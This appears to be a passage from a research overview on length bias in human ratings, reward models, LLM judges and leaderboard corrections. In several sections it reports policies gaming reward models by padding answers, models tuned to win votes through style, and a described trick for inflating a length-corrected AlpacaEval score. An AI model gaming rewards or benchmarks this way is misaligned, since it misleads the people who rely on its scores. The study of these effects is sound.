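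Raters also explained their choices in writing. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations for HelpSteer2-Preference and found that 23.6% discussed verbosity or succinctness, while 61.4% discussed correctness. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 31.2% of explanations contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "long". These figures are rough, since the 2024 paper found such words in 4.0% of the HelpSteer2-Preference explanations and the 2025 paper, using the same list, found them in 46.5%. Even an accurate count would miss raters who were influenced by length without noticing it.

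### When dimensions disagree about the winner

Separate scores for each dimension let researchers count how often two answers involve a trade-off. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, call a pair of answers conflicting if at least two dimensions favour different answers. They calculated the *conflict ratio*, the share of such pairs in a dataset, for HelpSteer and for BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

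| Dataset | Dimensions counted | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94% |
| BeaverTails | 2 | 53.83% |

Adding a dimension can create conflicts but never remove them, so the ratio for HelpSteer has to rise or stay level down the table. If a coin toss decided the winner on each dimension, two dimensions would conflict in 50% of pairs and five in 94%. By that comparison, knowing which BeaverTails answer is more helpful helps very little in predicting which is more harmless. HelpSteer's dimensions seem to agree much more often.

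Ties could account for much of that difference. HelpSteer scores are whole numbers from 0 to 4, so two answers often get the same score on a dimension, which then favours neither. Li and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties in the table. For their main experiment, they removed pairs that were tied on correctness or verbosity, which left 970 pairs for training. They then used 582 conflicting HelpSteer pairs to generate better answers. If those came from the training set, at least 60% of its pairs were in conflict, although the researchers may have selected pairs for the set partly because they conflicted.

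The ratio also depends on whether verbosity counts as good or bad. With five dimensions, verbosity must be one of them, but Li and colleagues don't list the dimensions they used for the three- and four-dimension ratios. Their experiments treat more verbosity as better, since they prompt a model to make its answers "more correct and verbose", and they presumably scored the pairs the same way. Under that scoring, if a page-long answer about eggs is rated more helpful and more verbose than a one-line answer, the pair does not count as a conflict, though it would if conciseness were the aim.

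When two dimensions have no ties, reversing one of them swaps their agreements and conflicts. For example, if the more correct answer is the less verbose one in 40% of pairs, correctness conflicts with verbosity in those pairs and with brevity in the other 60%. The figures of 11.86% to 17.94% therefore don't measure the share of pairs in which helpfulness conflicts with conciseness, which could be much higher.

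Other researchers have used the same scores both to encourage and to discourage verbosity. Wang and colleagues set verbosity to its maximum of 4 when they generated answers with a model trained on HelpSteer. A year later, Wang and colleagues combined the five HelpSteer2 scores into a single reward and gave verbosity a negative weight, −0.33 for one reward model and −0.4 for another. They chose the weights that best identified the preferred answers in a separate benchmark. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's answers without retraining it, also aims for lower verbosity.

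### How often the longer answer wins

The correlations allow a rough estimate of how often people prefer the longer of two answers. If length and helpfulness both followed bell curves, the longer answer would be more helpful about 56% of the time in HelpSteer, where the correlation is 0.20, and about 53% of the time in HelpSteer2, where it is 0.08. Helpfulness is a reasonable stand-in for preference here because the difference in helpfulness between two HelpSteer2 answers had a correlation of 0.90 with raters' direct choices.

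These correlations could understate the link between length and rated helpfulness among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training. They pool answers to different prompts, and a difficult prompt may lead to answers that are both long and poor, which would lower the overall correlation.

Even a preference this small can matter, because training with a weak KL penalty can magnify it, as in the first section's egg example.

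### Length and content rise together

These figures don't show whether length itself earned a higher rating. Suppose every additional fact in a dataset takes 20 words. A reward of 1 point per fact and a reward of 0.05 points per word then give every answer the same score, so they explain the raters' choices equally well. The two rewards differ only when an answer adds words without facts. A policy trained on the per-word reward could earn a point with 20 words of padding.

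*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a general limit of preference data. Many different rewards can explain the same comparisons, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't settle which is right. A feature that has no value in itself can therefore look the same as one that people care about. Length is especially hard to classify because it can affect quality in several ways, for example by making room for evidence or by tiring the reader. Separating these effects requires further assumptions or a different kind of data, such as experiments that deliberately vary length.

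HelpSteer's separate scores for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity are useful because they show that verbosity adds little to a prediction of helpfulness once correctness is known. But the scores are still opinions that people formed after seeing how long the answer was, so length may have influenced them.

### People who are paid to read

Raters also read under different conditions from users. For HelpSteer3-Preference, raters were asked in their guide to write 50 to 250 words explaining each helpfulness score, and were encouraged to check claims online. A rater doing this has to read the whole answer, while a user who is cooking may stop after the first line. In the earlier four-fact example, a paid rater may be closer to the patient reader, who was best served by all four facts.

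Raters could also be biased against long answers, which take more work to check when they have many tasks to get through. Unlike people who vote on answers to their own questions on public websites, the raters did not write the prompts, so they had to guess how much detail the person asking wanted.

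## Controlled tests of whether judges reward length itself

Experiments can separate the effects of length and content by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Researchers have mostly run such experiments on reward models and language-model judges, which can score thousands of altered answers cheaply.

### How much of the reward came from length

By 2023, researchers knew that reinforcement learning from human preferences made answers longer, but they largely dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much the increase in length mattered. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three collections of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers, and the one with more votes counts as better. RLCD contains conversations in which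 a model wrote both good answers and deliberately bad ones.

They grouped the answers into 20-token length ranges and compared each group's average reward before and after training. If training improved answers of a given length, rewards within the groups would rise. If it only made answers longer, rewards within the groups would stay the same, and the overall average would rise because more answers fell into the longer, higher-scoring groups.

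| Data | Tokens before training | Tokens after | Share of reward gain within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, about 98% of the gain in reward came from the shift to longer answers. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, which probably explains why length contributed less there. But when an answer earns more reward by supplying a missing fact, the extra text can move it into a longer group, and this method then attributes the gain to length. The 98% may therefore include gains from useful content as well as from padding.

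Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a set target length. OpenAI models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. By this test, reward models trained on thousands of comparisons were hardly more useful than the length formula, with win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%.

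The judges rewarded more than length. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than length-only training did (141 tokens versus 118), but the longest-of-eight answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive text is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty may have pushed the policy to lengthen its answers with fuller descriptions.

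They traced the growth in length mainly to the reward models. People preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model learned very little from most comparisons, and the longer answer had won in most of those it learned easily. As a result, its scores favored longer answers much more strongly than people did.

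### Adding padding and cutting content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five model judges prefer longer answers when the content is meant to stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, wrote a basic answer to each of 50 questions and an expanded version meant to add no new facts. The basic answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Each judge chose one of the two answers or declared a tie. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

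In a separate test, Soumik paired each of 25 complete answers, which averaged 485 words, with a copy that stopped after about 40% of the text. In these pairs, the judge should prefer the longer answer.

A judge has to respond to content to do well on both tests, but not to do well on just one. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get every truncated pair right, and one that called every pair a tie would get zero, the best possible score, on the padding test, though it would fail to mark the truncated answers as worse.

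The last column of the table shows the results when Soumik had the judges score five criteria, reason step by step, and compare each pair of answers in both orders.

| Judge | Padding score | Preferred the complete answer | Padding score, longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.36 |
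| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.14 |

All five judges usually judged the truncated answers worse, but Llama and the two Gemini models also favoured padding. The results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs, and it became positive under the longer instructions, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers concise answers. GPT-4o's result changed even more. A judge's preference for length therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the model. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

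The padding test also has flaws. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, but they don't test the effect of padding. The study also didn't have people judge the pairs. Elaboration can make a 64-word answer easier to follow without adding a fact, so some of the preference for longer answers may be reasonable. Soumik did make a small human comparison for formatting, in which two people preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose 57% of the time, while four of the five judges did so 73% to 97% of the time. A similar check for length would show how much of the +0.40 is error.

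The truncation test is also easy, because removing 60% of an answer leaves an obvious gap. A judge that passes might still miss the loss of one important sentence, such as a note on altitude for a cook in the mountains.

### When the right answer is the long one

Mathematics provides a clearer standard, because a correct answer should beat a wrong one whatever their lengths. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used this standard to test five reward models. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model wrote a correct solution and a wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then rewrote the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

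The table shows how often each reward model did so. The last two columns give the results after a correction that the researchers designed.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Long correct | Concise, corrected | Long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
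| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, released in 2023, couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Its score of 83.7% seems to come almost entirely from length, since it fell below 50% after the correction. The four newer models were much better at recognising correct solutions, but did worse when those solutions were long. For AllenAI's model, lengthening the correct solution must have reversed the ranking on at least a quarter of the problems.

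The long and short versions reach the same result, so a reward model meant to favour conciseness should score the short one higher. Its length penalty is too large if a wrong solution scores higher than the long correct one.

The correction works inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over the long correct solutions and over the concise correct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, rescaled to length 1, is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that roughly stands for "longer". They then removed the part of each answer's list that lies along that direction:

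$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

If $\mathbf{h}$ were (3, 4) and $\mathbf{p}$ were (1, 0), the new list would be (0, 4). The reward model scores the new list as usual, so it needs no retraining. This removes the information that the reward model was using, whether it favours long answers or penalises them. The gap for AllenAI's model shrank from 25 percentage points to about 6, but the gap for Skywork-Llama-8B fell only from 7.5 to 5.5. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

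Part of the apparent penalty could come from errors in the long solutions. Fein and colleagues checked the concise solutions but don't describe checking the longer rewrites. A small model that triples the length of a solution may introduce mistakes, which a good reward model should mark down. The success of the correction doesn't rule this out, because the direction it removes would also include any typical flaws in the rewrites.

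### Whether the bias has reversed

The developers of the newer reward models had tried to remove the preference for long answers from their training data. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect, and the mathematics results support this conclusion. But outside this test, the newer models don't generally prefer short answers. On RewardBench 2, rewards still rose with length for all five models, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 to 0.47 for the others. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues still describe reward models as usually favouring longer answers regardless of quality.

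These results are compatible because a reward model can give higher scores for useful extra content in ordinary long answers and still penalise padding. RewardBench 2 includes many kinds of requests, and its longer answers may contain more that is useful, while the mathematics test pads a finished solution to almost three times its length. The correlations also pool answers to different requests, as the HelpSteer correlations did. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of several hundred requests, the absolute correlation between length and reward within a request averaged only 0.10.

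The newer reward models favour length less than DeBERTa does, and at least in mathematics they can penalise padding too much. The test didn't include long wrong solutions, so it can't show whether extra length can still make a mistake look convincing.

### Words or information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a judge's view of an answer has two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two. On this account, judges prefer longer answers for the extra information they contain.

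One study estimates information mass with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is, given the question. Pasting the same answer three times triples its length but adds no information. When GPT-4 judged these tripled answers against its ordinary ones, the tripled answers won less than half the time. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly, though a judge that simply rewarded length would have preferred both.

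Hu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 for three sets of answers: one concise, one detailed, and one relevant and logical as well as detailed. People and GPT-4 compared these with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Answers | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% |

People also preferred the detailed answers, which supports the view that the judge was responding fairly to content. GPT-4 rated all three sets a few points higher than people did, with the largest gap for the concise answers, so on average it didn't favor length more than people did. Hu and colleagues also found that ten reward models all scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. They call this length bias, but people ranked the answers in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't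 show that the reward models were wrong.

However, a judge that agrees with people may still be unfair, because people may also take length as a sign of quality. When people compared each answer with another in the same 200-word range of lengths, they chose the concise answers 29.6% of the time and the detailed ones 56.0%. Differences in length therefore explained much of the preference for detailed answers, but not all of it.

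An answer can also gain information mass without becoming more useful to the reader. The boiling time of an ostrich egg adds information that a cook with a hen's egg doesn't need, and an invented fact can add as much as a true one. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of about 600 words, while people chose a much shorter one. A judge that rewards information mass overrates long answers when the reader needs only part of what they contain, even if it doesn't reward empty words.

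The evidence therefore supports both readings, depending on the judge and the kind of text. DeBERTa's results look like error. GPT-4's preference for detailed answers, which people shared, looks largely like a response to content. The padding results could fit either reading, because nobody measured whether readers found the elaboration useful.

### Removing the preference for length

If a preference for length is partly fair, removing all of it should make a judge worse. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this on WebGPT using *length balancing*, which discards comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often for any given difference in length. They then measured how often the reward model disagreed with the human choice, separately for questions they called length-sensitive and length-neutral.

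| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing more than doubled the failures on length-sensitive questions. Some of that increase comes from how the test was constructed, because Bu and colleagues sorted the comparisons by the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by a separate judgement of what each question needed. If the longer answer won most of the length-sensitive comparisons, any reward model that relies less on length will fail more often on them and less often on the others. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence that balancing removed something useful, but it is only about three percentage points.

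Their alternative lets the question decide how much length should count. The reward model produces a quality score $q$, trained to be unrelated to length, and a length score $l$. It also reads the question $x$ and chooses a weight $w$:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,l(x,y).$$

Policies trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers less than half as long as those trained with the standard one. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the balanced policy's answers 25% of the time and the standard policy's 45%, and rated the rest as ties. The adaptive policy beat the standard one 37% of the time and lost 28%, with answers about 13% shorter. This fits the earlier point that different questions need different lengths, though the weight can't account for differences between two readers who ask the same question.

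Balancing doesn't always hurt. When Singhal and colleagues used it on Stack, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and their judges preferred these answers to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model's accuracy was 52.6%, barely above chance. Stack's technical answers may have other features that a reward model can easily learn instead of length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee don't discard comparisons but generate additional ones designed to separate content from verbosity.

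### Pressure on other biases

Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a reward model has several biases, correcting one can lead the policy to exploit another. They trained a small Llama model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, repeating each setting four times. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions and didn't change on multiple-choice questions.

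Their explanation is that expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In Fein and colleagues' tests, when a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models preferred it to a wrong answer about 23 percentage points less often, on average. Lamparth, Fein and a third researcher worked on both papers, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

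Confidence and accuracy didn't change in the training runs without a penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes in the other runs. The explanation is less certain because the experiment didn't shorten answers while holding confidence fixed. Shorter answers may have lost accuracy for another reason, such as giving the model less room to work towards the answer. The experiment also used only one policy and one reward model.

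A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't measurably change how often the model gave in to users.

Ordinary tests of reward models can miss such side effects because they use a fixed set of answers, while training produces new ones. Suppose one policy's answers often express doubt and another's never do. A length penalty could make the first policy overconfident but not the second, even though the reward model, and therefore its test score, is the same in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere.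 This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

They also re-tested the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates the usual reward at each length and subtracts it. Across a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same request, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and the rewards from three of them were more strongly correlated with length than before. On mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction.

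Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a bias correction with at least two different starting models, either by training a policy with it or by using it to pick the best of many sampled answers. They also recommend tracking confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they reviewed reported enough of these results to show that a bias was gone and had not moved elsewhere.

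## Statistical corrections for length in rankings and benchmarks

People who run rankings of language models usually can't retrain the judge, but they can estimate how much its choices depend on answer length and adjust the scores. This section covers corrections for AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares two answers; Chatbot Arena, where the public votes; and HealthBench, where a model grades answers against doctors' criteria.

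### AlpacaEval at equal length

AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions typical of what people typed into a public demo of an early assistant. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's *win rate*, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

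Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, try to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice on instruction $x$ from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

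As in the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. The model term compares the general strength of the tested model $m$ with that of the baseline $b$. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. Because tanh levels off at 1, extra text counts for less once one answer is much longer than the other. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the judge's choices vary with length for this model. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

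After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining prediction over the 805 instructions. Suppose the model term is −0.5, the length coefficient $\phi_m$ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76. The tested model's predicted chance of winning is 56% with the length term and 38% without it.

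The correction was tested by giving several models an extra instruction. The concise instruction was "Be as concise as possible while still providing all the necessary information", and the verbose one asked for as much detail as possible. The table shows each win rate before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise instruction | No extra instruction | Verbose instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
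| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

Without the correction, changing one sentence in the prompt from a concise instruction to a verbose one could raise GPT-4 Turbo's score from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction removed about 90% of its gain from the verbose instruction and 70% of its loss from the concise one. Claude 2.1 still gained five points from the verbose instruction after the correction. Either the regression missed some of the judge's length bias, or Claude's detailed answers were better. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because the verbose instruction changes the content of answers as well as their length.

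On the public leaderboard, the correction mostly helped models that tended to write shorter answers, from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Some openly available models trained on preference data fell, including one from Snorkel that went from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues think such models may have exploited the judge's preference for length.

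Each model has its own $\phi_m$, so the correction can differ between models whose answers are equally short. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 and a small open model, Guanaco-7B, wrote answers of almost the same average length, about 1,370 characters. GPT-4 gained 13.2 points, which nearly doubled its odds of winning, while Guanaco gained nothing. The judge's choices presumably correlated more strongly with length for GPT-4's answers than for Guanaco's.

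### How well the correction holds up

Dubois and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, the largest public source of human votes at the time. Across 38 models, correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, relied on length in ways that the human voters did not.

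A closer match with the Arena ranking after correcting for length doesn't show that the right weight on length is zero. The Arena ranking used for comparison had no length correction, and Arena's operators later found that its voters also favoured longer answers. Removing all of the judge's preference for length may bring its ranking closer to the voters' than removing none, but removing only part might bring it closer still.

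A developer could also exploit the correction. Suppose a model cuts its answers to a few characters, except where it clearly beats the baseline at about the same length. Because the short answers all lose and only long ones win, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the simplest form of the correction raised it to 25.9%.

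They reduced the problem by adding a small penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness before its brevity. The manipulated answers then scored 12.2%, still more than three times their original score, even though most of them were useless. The manipulation would not be worthwhile, however, because three ordinary GPT-4 entries scored between 30.2% and 38.1% under the same correction.

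One tested alternative averages a model's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's with its win rate when its answer is shorter. This is simple, but one of the two win rates can depend on only a few answers. The same trick raised the score by 40.8 points.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a score $\beta$ for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduces *style control*, which adds features of the answers to the formula:

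$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

Each $z_k$ is a difference between the two answers in length, lists, headers or bold text, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly that difference predicts the votes. For length, $z$ is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined tokens, then rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. LMSYS estimates every $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together from the votes, then ranks the models by $\beta$ alone. The ranking therefore compares models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

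| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the votes.

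The table below shows some models' ranks before and after the correction. Models with similar scores can share a rank. The last column covers only difficult requests, which the site calls "hard prompts."

| Model | Original | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Both, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
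| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell furthest, which suggests that their style had won them votes. Llama 3.1 405B gained one place on hard prompts and none overall, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially. Controlling for length alone changed Claude 3 Opus's rank by only two places, while controlling for formatting alone changed it by eight. Even if length has the largest coefficient, it may not explain a particular model's position, because the effect on a model also depends on how unusual its answers are.

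### Llama 4 and features nobody counted

In April 2025, Meta entered the Arena, by then called LMArena, with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. It came second, and its answers were often long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. Meta had released a different version to the public, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to voters, and it changed its rules for submissions.

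Style control had moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. It could adjust for length and formatting, but not for enthusiasm or flattery. The two versions may also have differed in substance, so the drop from second to 32nd doesn't measure how many votes came from style.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extend the correction to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges that this analysis is still observational, since a positive tone might go with better answers. In 2025 the site made the style-controlled ranking its default. The data company Scale AI runs a competing ranking, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes a section on style control.

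### Confounder or mediator

LMSYS calls length a *confounder*, while Dubois and colleagues call it a *mediator*. The two terms have different implications for whether to correct for length.

Suppose one hospital has more deaths than another because it takes the sickest patients. Severity of illness is a confounder because it affects both which hospital patients go to and whether they survive. Comparing equally sick patients is therefore fairer. Now suppose one hospital saves more lives because its surgeons operate sooner. Waiting time is a mediator because the hospital saves those lives by shortening it. Comparing only patients who waited equally long would hide that advantage.

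The model that writes an answer affects its length, and length in turn affects the judge's preference. Dubois and colleagues consider length an undesirable mediator and want to know how the judge would compare the models if length had no influence. That makes sense if the extra length is padding. But if a model writes longer answers because it covers more of what the user needs, holding length fixed removes some of its real advantage.

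Suppose model A gives two facts in 40 words, and model B gives four facts in 80 words. Voters care only about facts, and each extra fact adds 0.5 to the difference inside $\sigma$. B's two extra facts add 1, so B wins 73% of the votes. If every fact in the data takes 20 words, a regression that includes length but not the number of facts estimates an effect of 0.5 for every 20 words. Removing that effect reduces B's win rate to 50%, which gives B no credit for its two extra facts.

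Now suppose that voters reward length itself, at the same rate of 0.5 for every 20 words. Model C gives the same two facts as A but uses 80 words. C also wins 73% of the votes, and the correction again reduces this to 50%. This time the correction is right, because C tells the reader nothing more than A does. Without it, C would gain 23 percentage points from padding.

The votes and lengths are identical in the two cases, so the regression gives the same result for both. In the first case, the number of facts is a confounder because it increases both length and votes. LMSYS acknowledges this possibility and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

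Such an omission can change a coefficient substantially. In LMSYS's own regressions, the coefficient for lists is 0.111 when only formatting is included, but falls to 0.031 when length is added. Most of the apparent effect of lists therefore came from lists being more common in longer answers. The coefficient for length might fall in the same way if the regression included a good measure of content, and it would fall to zero in the example with voters who care only about facts.

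Real voters probably respond to both the information in an answer and its length, as the padding experiments suggest model judges do. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and formatting. Such trials would help separate the two effects if they varied padding independently of content. Randomly asking models for longer answers would change both padding and content.

### HealthBench and the charge for length

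HealthBench, an OpenAI test, measures the content of answers to health questions. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote a rubric for each question, and a model grader checks which criteria an answer meets.

As with other rubrics, longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, explains that extra text can add valuable information, but that unnecessarily long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians. Developers could also use length to raise their scores without making a model more useful in practice. OpenAI therefore adjusts the score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

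$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - k \times \frac{\text{mean length} - 2{,}000}{500}.$$

Length here is the number of characters in the final answer. The correction leaves the score unchanged when answers average 2,000 characters, subtracts $k$ points for every 500 characters above that, and adds $k$ points for every 500 below it. On the main version of HealthBench, $k$ is 2.99.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, had a raw score of 55.6 and a mean length of 1,764 characters. Its answers averaged 236 characters below the reference length, so it gained 236/500 × 2.99, or 1.4 points, for an adjusted score of 57.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same rule. GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 56.9 and a mean length of 1,760 characters, for an adjusted score of 58.3 after OpenAI corrected a mistake in how it had first run the test.

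| Model | Raw score | Mean length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

Adjusting for length moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last and GPT-6 Astra from sixth to first. GPT-5.1 loses 13.3 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest raw scores in the table.

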